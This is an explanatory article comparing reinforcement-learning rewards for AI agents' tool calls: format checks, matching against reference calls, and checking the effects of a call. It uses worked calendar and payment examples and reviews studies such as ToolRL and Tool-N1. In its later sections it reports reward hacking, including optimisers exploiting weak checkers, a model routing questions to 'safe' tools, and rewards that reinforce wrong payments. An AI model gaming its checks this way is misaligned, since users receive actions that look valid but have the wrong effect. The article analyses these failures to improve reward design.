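# Rewarding AI agents for well-formed tool calls or for correct effects

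## Tool calls, their effects, and the ways a call can be right

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software that lets it look things up and change things. On its own, a language model only produces text. To send an email, move a file or refund an order, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, and a separate program carries it out. Developers train models to make these calls partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

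A score can measure the tool call itself, by its form or its similarity to a call an expert wrote, or it can measure what happened after the call ran. The two kinds of score often agree. When they disagree, scoring the call itself can reward a model for a well-formed call that does the wrong thing, or give it no reward for an unexpected call that does the right thing.

### How a tool call works

A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as `get_weather` or `send_email`. Each tool has a schema, a formal description that gives its name, lists its arguments (the values the function takes), and specifies each argument's type and whether it is required. Schemas are usually written in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values that programs use to exchange data.

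Take a calendar with a tool named `update_event`. Its schema has two required arguments, the event's identifier and the new start time. A third argument, `notify`, is optional: it takes the value "all" or "none", and the calendar assumes "none" if the call leaves it out. A complete call looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_17",
    "start": "2026-12-10T16:00",
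    "notify": "all"
  }
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns a call. The application runs its own code with the call's arguments, then sends the output back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. The model never runs the tool itself. Lambert explains in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* that a model can only emit tokens, the fragments of words that language models process and generate. What happens after the model emits a call depends on ordinary code, which has its own defaults and bugs.

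Some tools only fetch information, while others change the state, which is the stored data that tools can read and alter, such as database records or files. In the calendar, the state is the list of events. State persists between calls, and the model often has to keep track of where it is stored. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software, gives the example of a shop. A `create_basket` tool returns an identifier, the server keeps the basket's contents, and the model must include the identifier in every later `add_item` call.

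### One request, six outputs

Suppose a user says, "Move my 3 pm review with Dana to 4 pm," and the calendar has two reviews that day, `evt_17` with Dana at 3 pm and `evt_18` with Omar at 2 pm. The person who wrote this task for a dataset recorded the call shown above as the right answer, or reference call.

A model might write the same call but leave off the closing brackets. The text is then not valid JSON, so the application cannot read it and nothing happens. If the brackets balance but the arguments are `{"event_id": "evt_17", "new_time": "4 pm"}`, the application can read the call, but the call breaks the schema because the tool has no argument named `new_time` and the required `start` is missing.

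If one character of the reference call is changed so that the identifier reads `evt_18`, the call still fits the schema, and the calendar runs it without returning an error. Omar gets a message that his review has moved to 4 pm, while Dana's stays at 3 pm. Under the Model Context Protocol, a request for an unknown tool produces a protocol error, and a badly formatted date produces a result with the flag `isError` set to true, but a successful change to the wrong record produces an ordinary result.

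The calendar also has a `shift_event` tool, which the model might call with `{"event_id": "evt_17", "minutes": 60, "notify": "all"}`. The tool name and arguments differ from those in the reference, but the call leaves the calendar exactly as the user wanted.

In another attempt, the model makes the reference call and then calls `create_event`, which adds a second review with Dana at 4 pm. The original event has moved, as the user asked, but the calendar now has a duplicate.

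Finally, the model makes the reference call but omits `notify`. The record is right, but nobody tells Dana, who turns up at 3. This can happen with real calendars too. Google's *Events* documentation for updating a Google Calendar event lists a separate parameter for which guests receive a notification, with the values "all", "externalOnly" and "none".

### The levels of correctness

A call parses if software can read it as JSON. It is schema-valid if it also fits the tool's schema, regardless of what it does when it runs. Rule-based programs can check this before the call runs. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for choosing among many tools, checks that the function exists, that the argument names match and all required arguments are present, and that the values have the right types. *Gecko* (2026), a tool simulator, also enforces any limits in the schema, such as numeric ranges and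 lists of allowed values.

Call matching compares the tool name, argument names and argument values with those of the reference call. A final-state check ignores the calls and tests the stored data after the agent has finished, which here means testing whether `evt_17` starts at 4 pm. It can also test whether everything the task did not mention stayed the same, a requirement called the frame condition. Some effects, such as Dana knowing about the new time, are outside the database.

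| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Matches the reference | Leaves the requested state | Changes nothing else | Reaches Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets missing | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| `new_time` for `start` | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Omar's review moved | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| `shift_event` by 60 minutes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reference call plus duplicate | yes | yes | yes, with an extra call | yes | no | yes |
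| `notify` omitted | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

A single output can fail in one column and still succeed in later ones, although Lambert describes the history of tool-use benchmarks as a progression from format through tool selection and consistency to full tasks. A call must parse to fit the schema, but the `shift_event` call doesn't match the reference and still succeeds in every column to the right of that one. A call that never runs changes nothing else, so an agent that does nothing satisfies the frame condition.

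Call matching also scores `shift_event` and the omitted `notify` the same way, though only the omission is a mistake. It detects Dana's missing message only if the scorer compares optional arguments. A check of the event record would not detect it at all.

A call that matches the reference exactly can still have the wrong effect. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined 335 failures in software that lets agents operate graphical interfaces, and traced 82 of them to the execution phase, where tools accept, translate or run an action without checking it properly. One cause is the adapter, the code between the call and the function, which fills in defaults and rewrites arguments. If it changes what an argument means, a schema-valid call runs the wrong operation. For example, if a calendar adapter read 16:00 in the wrong time zone, even the reference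 call would use the wrong time.

A schema check catches only some kinds of tool-call error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, lists seven types from an earlier taxonomy called ToolScan. Invalid formatting shows up at parsing, and invented function names, wrong argument names and wrong argument types all violate the schema. A schema check can miss the other three types, which are wrong argument values, repeated calls and missing calls. A wrong value can still have the right type, and a tool's schema doesn't specify how many calls a task needs.

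Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared the validity and correctness of tool calls without training any models. The paper used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks a model's calls against expected ones without running them. Verma let three small open models answer freely, then forced their output to fit the schema by blocking any token that would break it. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid outputs rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid output every time, and forcing the schema did not change their accuracy (55.5% and 54.5%). Verma thinks Qwen's small gain came from calls that were right in substance but badly written, though the records are not enough to confirm this. The models were small and each of the five runs used only 40 items per category, so the exact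 figures matter less than the finding that more than four in ten calls were wrong even when all the output was valid.

The same test included requests that none of the available tools suited. The correct response was to make no call, which Mistral-7B did only 46% of the time. A schema describes the calls a tool accepts, but doesn't help in deciding whether to make one.

*ContractRL* (2026), a method for training models to repair faulty calls, uses schema validity as a diagnostic, then runs each accepted call in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the tools, to check its result and side effects. In an adversarial test with malformed error feedback, 78% of outputs fitted the schema and 72% succeeded when run. This gap is much narrower than Verma's, although the tasks and measures differ too much for the two to be comparable. A schema check is evidently a better proxy for success in some settings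 than in others.

### From a score to a change in the model

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the model in training. The checker (many papers say "verifier") is the program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded, and the reward is the resulting number. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest kind of reward, which is 1 if the task succeeded by the end and 0 if it did not.

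Such a reward is sparse, with one score for the whole attempt. On the software engineering tasks of Hou and colleagues, rollouts by the open model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 83.7 turns, and each rollout received a single 0 or 1. A dense reward scores parts of the attempt or single steps. *ToolVerse* (2026) scores every turn, and gives a turn zero if a call is missing or does not match. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), on agents that can either click through a screen or call tools, combines a sparse reward of plus or minus 1 over up to 50 steps with a bonus for each new call that runs without error and does more than look something up, whether or not the task succeeds. Repeating the same call brings no further bonus. In the calendar example, a model would still get the bonus for moving Omar's review, so the outcome score would have to outweigh it.

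Training then turns rewards into changes to the model. A widely used procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used to train a well-known reasoning model. *TAPO* (2026) describes it as the de facto algorithm for training agents that use tools. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

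$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four rollouts of the calendar task produce the four schema-valid outputs: Omar's review moved, `shift_event`, the duplicate, and the omitted `notify`. A checker that requires the right record, no other change and a message to Dana scores them 0, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, computed over all four as in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The `shift_event` rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

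The same four rollouts teach something else under each of the other rewards:

| What earns a reward of 1 | Omar's review moved | `shift_event` | Duplicate | `notify` omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call fits the schema | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reference call appears | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dana's review is at 4 pm | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| The same, and nothing else changed | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
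| The same, and Dana gets the message | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A matcher that only checks that the attempt contains the reference call reinforces the duplicate and discourages the only faultless output. A stricter matcher that also penalised extra calls would give all four rollouts zero. Their advantages would then also be zero, as in the table's first row, where every rollout earns 1.

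A model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward, because the learning signal comes from differences in reward within the group. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ for a group of G rollouts from a model that succeeds with probability p. With a 5% success rate and four rollouts, the probability is 81%. Some variants of GRPO discard such groups and others skip the division by the standard deviation, but neither change produces a learning signal from them.

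GRPO in its basic form also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Under the reward that forbids other changes, every token in the duplicate rollout gets −1.00, so training discourages the correct `update_event` call along with the needless `create_event`. *TAPO* criticizes the assumption that every step contributed equally.

Some researchers reward the call itself, as ToolRL does with partial credit for names and arguments, because comparing a call with a reference is easy and can grade every step. Others reward only the final state, on the grounds that a user who wants a meeting moved does not care which function moves it. A stricter version also checks what else changed, so an agent that moves the meeting but leaves a duplicate gets no reward. Rewarding effects requires an environment where the calls can run, and a half-trained model could do damage in a real inbox, so many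 developers simulate the environment. According to Lambert, the makers of Kimi K3 trained it on mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack.

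## The case for rewarding the call itself

A developer who rewards the call itself can skip the work of building a mock inbox. Training needs only a list of requests with the right call beside each one. Since every step gets a score, and a nearly right call can get partial credit, the model can start learning long before it completes a whole task. The form of the call also has to come first, because a call that software cannot read has no effect.

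In *ResT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach over giving one reward at the end of a long task. They consider a score for the final output noisy when a task has several acceptable results, as many do (a request for recommendations, for example). Long attempts are also slow and expensive to run, since the model has to wait for tools and some attempts take much longer than others. Lin and colleagues instead split a conversation with K steps into K separate exercises. In each one, the model sees the recorded conversation up to that step and has to produce only the next action. If the task is to look up Dana's review and then move it, the second exercise already contains the lookup result, so no tool has to run.

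### Where reference calls come from

Call matching needs many reference calls that developers have some reason to trust. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) generated such calls automatically in *APIGen*. They collected 3,673 executable functions, had four language models write user requests and the calls that would answer them, and put every pair through three filters. The format filter discarded invalid JSON and calls that named a nonexistent function or argument. The execution filter ran each remaining call and discarded those that failed. For the semantic filter, another language model judged whether the request, call and result fitted together.

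Of about 159,000 pairs, the format filter rejected 10,000, the execution filter 36,000 and the semantic filter 23,000. Only one rejected pair in seven failed on format, although some of the execution failures were missing arguments or wrong types, which a full schema check would also catch. Call matching is plausible as a reward because each remaining reference call ran successfully at least once and passed a second model's check that it did what the user wanted. Developers can then compare new calls with it as often as they like without running anything.

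The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) uses the same kind of comparison for testing. A program parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function name at the root and the arguments as branches, and compares it with the reference tree. Unlike in a raw text comparison, spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the result. According to *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 2,501 of the 4,441 items in the leaderboard's third version use syntax-tree matching. Another 1,122 test whether the model refrains from calling an unsuitable tool, and 800 are multi-turn tasks, where the program checks the resulting state. A model trained to match reference calls is therefore tested mostly by the same kind of matching.

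### How ToolRL scores a call

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) turned call matching into a graded reward with two parts. The format reward is 1 if the output contains, in the right order, the required markers for the start and end of the model's reasoning, tool calls and reply to the user, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and depends on the calls themselves.

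Let G be the set of reference calls for a step and P the set of calls the model made, with N_G and N_P the tool names in each. The first component is the overlap of tool names, meaning the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

The second component does the same for argument names. For each reference call g, let K_g be its set of argument names and L_g the set in the model's call that the scorer has paired with it. The third component adds up m_g, the number of arguments in g whose values the model's call matches exactly:

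$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{|K_g \cap L_g|}{|K_g \cup L_g|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{g \in G} m_g$$

If a step needs several calls, the scorer chooses the pairing that gives the highest total, R_max. The highest possible total, S_max, is one point for the tool names, one for each reference call's argument names, and one for each argument value. The last step rescales the result:

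$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The calendar call has three arguments, so its maximum total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. If the model gets one value wrong, it scores 4 of 5, which gives a correctness reward of 6 × 0.8 − 3 = 1.8. With the format point it earns 2.8 out of a possible 4. Here is how the formula treats several of the calendar outputs, assuming that all of them have their markers in order:

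| Output | Tool name | Argument names | Values | Correctness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference call | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| `evt_18` for `evt_17` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| `notify` omitted | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| `new_time` for `start` | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Brackets missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

Suppose a model in early training produces the four faulty outputs and never the reference call. An all-or-nothing matcher gives each of them zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With ToolRL's reward, GRPO assigns them advantages of about +0.97, +0.75, −0.15 and −1.57, in the order of the table. Training moves the model away from unreadable calls and towards nearly complete ones. (The largest push goes to the call that moves Omar's review, since it is the closest to the reference.)

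### What the training achieved

Qian and colleagues trained on only 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, a general dataset in which the right response is sometimes to answer without a tool. Another 1,000 came from xLAM, the collection that APIGen produced, and 1,000 from Hammer, which replaces tool and argument names with random ones so that the model has to read the descriptions. As in *ResT*, each exercise was a single step. The model wrote four responses to each request, and every run needed two A100 graphics processors.

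They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They compared the results with those of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. The table gives accuracy in percent on BFCL and on API-Bank, a test with 73 tools and multi-turn dialogues.

| Model | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, fine-tuned | BFCL, ToolRL | API-Bank, untrained | API-Bank, fine-tuned | API-Bank, ToolRL |
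|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 59.1 |

The gains over the untrained models are large, except for the 7B model on API-Bank. The comparison with fine-tuning is harder to interpret because fine-tuning left the 7B model worse than before, so much of ToolRL's 22-point lead on BFCL comes from a poor baseline. ToolRL had no lead there with Llama. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they fine-tuned only on examples in which the teacher model had made the correct call. With the same 5,518 examples, reinforcement learning reached 83.2% on BFCL's single-turn tasks and fine-tuning reached 82.7%. Reinforcement learning had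 one practical advantage here, since it needed no worked reasoning from a stronger model.

ToolRL's 7B model scored 86% on BFCL's single-turn syntax matching and 18% on its multi-turn tasks. The untrained model had scored 66% and 4%, so training on single steps improved performance on longer tasks, though the model still failed most of them. Feng and colleagues later trained the same base model with ToolRL's reward and got 13% on the multi-turn tasks, averaged over five runs. They also measured 48% on BFCL overall for the untrained model, while ToolRL had reported 42%. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence about the rewards.

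Supporters of rewarding the call respond to the low multi-turn score by arguing that the skill carries over to tasks with no reference calls. Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining several facts, scoring only the final answer. The 1.5B model rose from 20.8% to 44.0%, the 3B Qwen model from 52.0% to 60.0%, and Llama from 34.4% to 52.0%. The 7B model rose only from 69.6% to 72.0%, a gain of three questions. The smaller models, at least, made real gains on an outcome that the reward never measured. Part of these gains may come from learning to use the search tool at all, since the 1.5B model searched 0.61 times per question before training and 1.19 times after. Searching also doesn't change a database, so the test doesn't show whether the skill carries over to tasks that do, such as moving a meeting.

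### How much credit a nearly right call should get

Qian and colleagues varied the reward to find out which parts mattered. The table shows overall BFCL accuracy for three of their models.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Equal weight for format and correctness | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Sudden shift of weight to correctness | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 |
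| Gradual shift of weight to correctness | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| Exact match for tool names and argument names | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| Exact match for all arguments of a call | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
| Exact match for everything | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

Equal weights lowered accuracy in all three models, which supports the usual practice of making format the smaller part of the reward. Shifting the weights during training was meant to let a model learn the easier part first. A gradual shift helped two of the three models, but a sudden shift after 30 training steps hurt all of them. In a separate test, Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, which cut the 1.5B model's accuracy to 33.2%.

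The last three rows are the main evidence for partial credit. Accuracy falls as the matching gets stricter, by more than 8 points for the 1.5B model and Llama and by less than 2 for the 3B Qwen model. With the strictest reward, the 1.5B model still wrote calls almost as well as before (76% on single-turn syntax matching, against 78%), but its score for leaving unsuitable tools alone fell from 56% to 12% because it had learned to call a tool nearly every time. Llama's score for writing calls, by contrast, fell from 74% to 52%.

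Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. Their Tool-N1 models earn a reward of 1 if the output has its reasoning and call markers and every tool name, argument name and value matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained a 7B model that got 0.2 for correct reasoning format and another 0.2 for the right function name, even if the rest of the call was wrong. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, the all-or-nothing model averaged 84.8% and the partial-credit model 82.6%. The gap was wider on the more realistic "live" requests, at 80.4% against 76.6%. The researchers suspect that partial credit taught the model to earn reward for superficial features of a call without getting the whole call right.

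The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Zhang and colleagues gave no partial credit for arguments, so their graded reward gave the same score to a call with one wrong value as to a call with only the function name right. They also started with a larger model and prepared nearly 70,000 examples. A model that often gets the whole call right will produce groups with both ones and zeros, so partial credit matters less for it than for a 1.5B model that rarely does.

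Feng and colleagues compared the two rewards on the same 7B base model. The model scored 57.0% on BFCL and 61.8% on API-Bank with ToolRL's reward, and 53.9% and 60.5% with Tool-N1's. They then kept ToolRL's reward but changed which examples the model trained on. Late in training, many examples produced almost the same reward for every response, even with partial credit, so their method, ToolSample, drops examples the model has mastered or still finds far too hard. It also shifts the reward's weight from format to names and then to argument values, which models learn last. ToolSample raised BFCL accuracy to 60.3% and the multi-turn score from 13.3% to 18.5%.

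A third option is to multiply the parts of the score instead of adding them. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, built an assistant for financial advisers and defined correctness as

$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

where S_name is 0 if the model invents a tool name and 1 otherwise, S_comp is the share of required tools that the model called, and S_acc is the accuracy of the arguments. If any factor is zero, so is the product, and good arguments cannot make up for the wrong tool. Separate terms reward correct format and few steps, and a penalty of 10 for breaking financial rules outweighs everything else.

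On 500 queries from the company's own records, switching from an additive to a multiplicative reward reduced the tool error rate from 22% to 15% and raised task completion from 80% to 88%. Liu also tried a plain success-or-failure reward, which did slightly better than the additive one, with 21% errors and 82% completion. So partial credit helped in this setting only when a wrong tool cancelled it. The benchmark is private, so no one else can repeat the comparison.

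ToolRLA only partly relies on call matching, because it measures argument accuracy by running the calls in a sandbox. The sandbox needs upkeep that call matching avoids. When someone renamed a field in one of the company's systems, every call got an accuracy score of zero for two days.

### Call rewards in 2026

ToolRL's formula is still used for both small and large models. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the online retailer Shopee applied it unchanged to the tool-use part of training for CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or close to it. The model scored 19.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, up from 12.0% for its predecessor, but its score on the older single-turn syntax matching fell from 86.5% to 83.7%. Shopee changed the whole training process between the two models, so neither result can be attributed to the reward. *SAW* (2026), which covers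 balancing several rewards, and *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) also use the ToolRL scoring scheme.

Other researchers keep the partial credit but make it conditional, much as Liu did. *MATCH* (2026) checks arguments only if the tool name is right, and *HiDiffTIR* (2026) applies the same rule in multi-turn training. *CorrGRPO* (2026) counts an argument's value only if the argument's name is correct. Format now tends to carry little weight. In *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), for example, it makes up a tenth of the score for tool calls.

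In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a call that does not parse earns nothing. Otherwise the model gets 0.2 for format, up to 0.3 for tool names and up to 0.5 for arguments, and loses 0.1 for each extra call. If no tool suits the request, the model earns the full reward by making no call. The study also uses this scoring function for its test results, so a high test score shows that the model learned to match references but not whether the calls would have worked.

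Developers who have an environment to run calls in sometimes still reward the call itself. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains models with live tools and could score results alone, but it still gives about 0.33 for a call with the right name and wrong arguments, and about 0.66 for a well-formed call that fails when it runs. It also gives smaller bonuses for choosing the right tools and matching argument values. Call matching here provides early feedback and is only part of the definition of success.

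The *ResT* experiments are the best evidence of how call matching affects newer base models. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, ordinary GRPO training with call rewards raised Qwen3-8B from 33.0% to 36.0% and Qwen3-14B from 36.6% to 38.9%. But it lowered Qwen3-4B-2507, the strongest of the four models before training, from 48.0% to 41.6%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three. A model that handles long tasks fairly well can evidently lose some of that ability when trained on single steps.

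Lin and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO's equal treatment of all tokens. The reward depends mostly on a few tokens, such as tool names and arguments, about which the model is usually quite certain. The reasoning before the call contains many more tokens with much higher entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and these make the training signal noisier. *ResT* therefore weights each part of the output roughly in proportion to

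$$\frac{1}{1 - e^{-H}}$$

where H is the average entropy of that part. By this formula, a part with an entropy of 0.1 gets more than six times the weight of a part with an entropy of 1. As training goes on, the method shifts weight from format towards arguments and reasoning.

With this change, the 8B model reached 40.1%, the 14B model 44.3% and the 4B model 50.4%. The 4B model's score is just above the 50.0% of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, but only 2.4 points above its own score without extra training.

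## What format checks and call matching reward by mistake

In the calendar example, ToolRL's reward most strongly reinforced the call that moved Omar's review, because the group contained no better call. Developers who reward calls expect this reinforcement to lead to the right effect eventually, as the model's calls get closer to the reference. A payment example shows how this can fail.

### How training can reinforce a wrong payment

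Suppose an agent has a `send_payment` tool with three arguments: `payee`, `amount` and `currency`. A call that names the wrong payee but gets everything else right scores 2.8 out of 4 on ToolRL's scale. An output with garbled markers and no readable call scores −3. The agent makes four attempts at each request, as in ToolRL's training.

| The four attempts | ToolRL rewards | Advantages | Advantages if only an exact match earns 1 |
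|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong payees, one unreadable | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, −3 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | all 0 |
| One right call, three wrong payees | 4, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One right call, two wrong payees, one unreadable | 4, 2.8, 2.8, −3 | +0.86, +0.42, +0.42, −1.70 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first group the mean reward is 1.35 and the standard deviation about 2.51, so each wrong payment gets (2.8 − 1.35) / 2.51, or +0.58. Training makes all three payments more likely, including the tokens that name the wrong person. In the second group the same payments get −0.58 because they are compared with a right one. Surprisingly, the wrong payments still gain in the third group, even though it contains a right call, because the unreadable output lowers the mean to 1.65.

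An all-or-nothing reward never reinforces a wrong payment, but it gives the first group no signal at all.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *CoRPO*. Under GRPO, a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average, which happens most on hard tasks and early in training. They propose never letting the baseline fall below the lowest score that counts as correct. If that score were 4, every attempt in the first group would get a negative advantage. They tested the change on models that judge answers in maths and coding, so its effect on tool calls is an open question.

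Giving correctness more weight doesn't change the advantages in the first group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so three equal rewards and one lower one always produce advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, however large the gap. The weights matter only when a group contains at least three different scores. In the third group, the wrong payments would get a negative advantage only if they scored below the midpoint between the right call and the unreadable one, which is 0.5 on ToolRL's scale.

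All this describes a single training update and doesn't show that a model trained this way ends up paying the wrong people. Most of the tokens in a wrong payment are correct, and the purpose of partial credit is to teach the model to write them. Groups like the first also become rare as unreadable outputs do. The danger is that the model never tries the right payee. Four equally wrong payments all have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't correct them.

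### What happened in training

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, trained Qwen3-8B on questions that need up to six tool calls, many of which depend on earlier results. Their reward uses no reference calls. It gives 1 point for readable output, up to 3 for fitting the schemas, 1 if every call runs, and 5 for the right final answer. They chose 5 because, with lower weights, the model learned to write valid calls that ran but gave wrong answers, and training stalled there. They tuned the weights informally and did not compare settings in detail. Their account is consistent with the midpoint rule, since a valid attempt with a wrong answer earns 5 of the 10 points, halfway between an unreadable attempt and a perfect one. With any lower weight on the answer, that attempt would score above the midpoint and gain in a group like the third.

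A second failure appeared when Kulkarni and colleagues removed the schema points but kept the point for calls that ran without error. The model began sending most questions to a few "safe" tools that ran reliably, regardless of what was asked. Its accuracy on single-call questions was 87%, compared with 94% for a model rewarded only for format and the final answer.

With all four parts in place, the model reached 98.6% overall. So a reward can give valid but wrong calls a good deal of credit and still produce a model that gets nearly everything right, as long as the outcome carries enough weight. ToolRL's reward has no term for the outcome and relies instead on the reference call and the checker's comparison with it.

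### What a weak checker lets through

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers by fuzzing, or feeding a program many deliberately faulty inputs to see which it accepts. The tool-call part of the study used three toy tools, for scheduling an event, sending an email and searching. Ray made 500 wrong calls, with faults such as a wrong tool name, a wrong value or a duplicated argument, and added checks one at a time.

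| Checks in place | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required argument names are present | 437 |
| … and the tool name is right | 374 |
| … and the argument values are right | 187 |
| … and there are no extra arguments | 124 |
| … and no argument appears twice | 62 |
| … and the output is exactly one JSON object | 0 |

Checking values removed the most errors, but the size of each drop mostly reflects how Ray built the test. The counts fall in multiples of about 62, as they would if the study's eight kinds of fault were equally common. Real models make some kinds of mistakes more often than others.

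Ray then ran two simple optimisers against the weakest checker. One kept the output templates that earned reward and varied them. The other used a policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, but adjusted a table with one number per template instead of a neural network. Both ended with a perfect average reward of 1.00, while the strictest checker accepted only 15% and 18% of their outputs. When the strictest checker supplied the reward, the two optimisers reached 0.79 and 0.92. In 98 of 100 trials, two queries to the weakest checker were enough to find a loophole.

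Ray wrote the faulty checkers for the study and chose faults to suit them, so none of these figures indicates how common such bugs are in real training code. A test of `jsonschema`, an existing open-source validator, doesn't show this either, because it rejected all 80 wrong calls only because it could not parse any of the strings. The experiments do establish that an optimiser can learn to exploit a checker from repeated rewards, without access to its code.

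The mistakes trained models make are a better guide to which checks matter. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compared three fine-tuned models on BFCL requests that need several functions. Between 0% and 2% of outputs were unreadable. Another 7% to 10% had the right number of calls but a wrong function name or, more often, a wrong value. Between 5.5% and 36% had the wrong number of calls. These models would have had almost nothing left to learn from a format reward. In pilot runs for *Synthesize and Reward*, the score for valid calls likewise levelled off well before the model reliably picked the right tools.

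### Right calls that the matcher rejects

Checking values closes the largest hole in Ray's test, but it requires a reference, and a reference records only one way of being right. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, ran into this while building a program that picks the cheapest model able to make each call correctly. They needed to score calls from many datasets without running them, and started with BFCL's syntax-tree matcher. It had five recurring faults:

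- It rejected a list whose order did not matter if the order differed from the reference.
- It treated every argument in the reference as required, even when the model had left one out and the tool's default was the same value.
- It failed strings over capital letters, spaces, punctuation or the format of a timestamp.
- It could not compare nested objects.
- It could not tell a list of acceptable answers from an answer that was itself a list of lists.

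Repairing the matcher made little difference on BFCL's own single-turn tests. Of 2,351 calls by GPT-5.3-chat, the original matcher rejected 67 that the repaired one accepted, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. Across five datasets, the original matcher rejected 79,446 of 155,611 calls that the repaired one accepted. On xLAM, which supplied a quarter of ToolRL's training examples, measured accuracy rose from 17% to 82%. These large differences come from using the original matcher on data it was not designed for, and developers who write a matcher for their own dataset should do much better. The repaired matcher also carries risks, because it accepts longer strings that another model rates as similar enough in meaning.

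A false negative lowers a model's benchmark score by a point, but in training it can reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose `currency` is optional and defaults to euros, and the reference call specifies euros anyway. A call that pays the right person and omits the currency is correct, but ToolRL's published formula gives it 2.4 because one argument name and one value are missing. The call that pays the wrong person gets 2.8. In a group with two calls of each kind, the wrong payments get an advantage of +1.00 and the right ones get −1.00.

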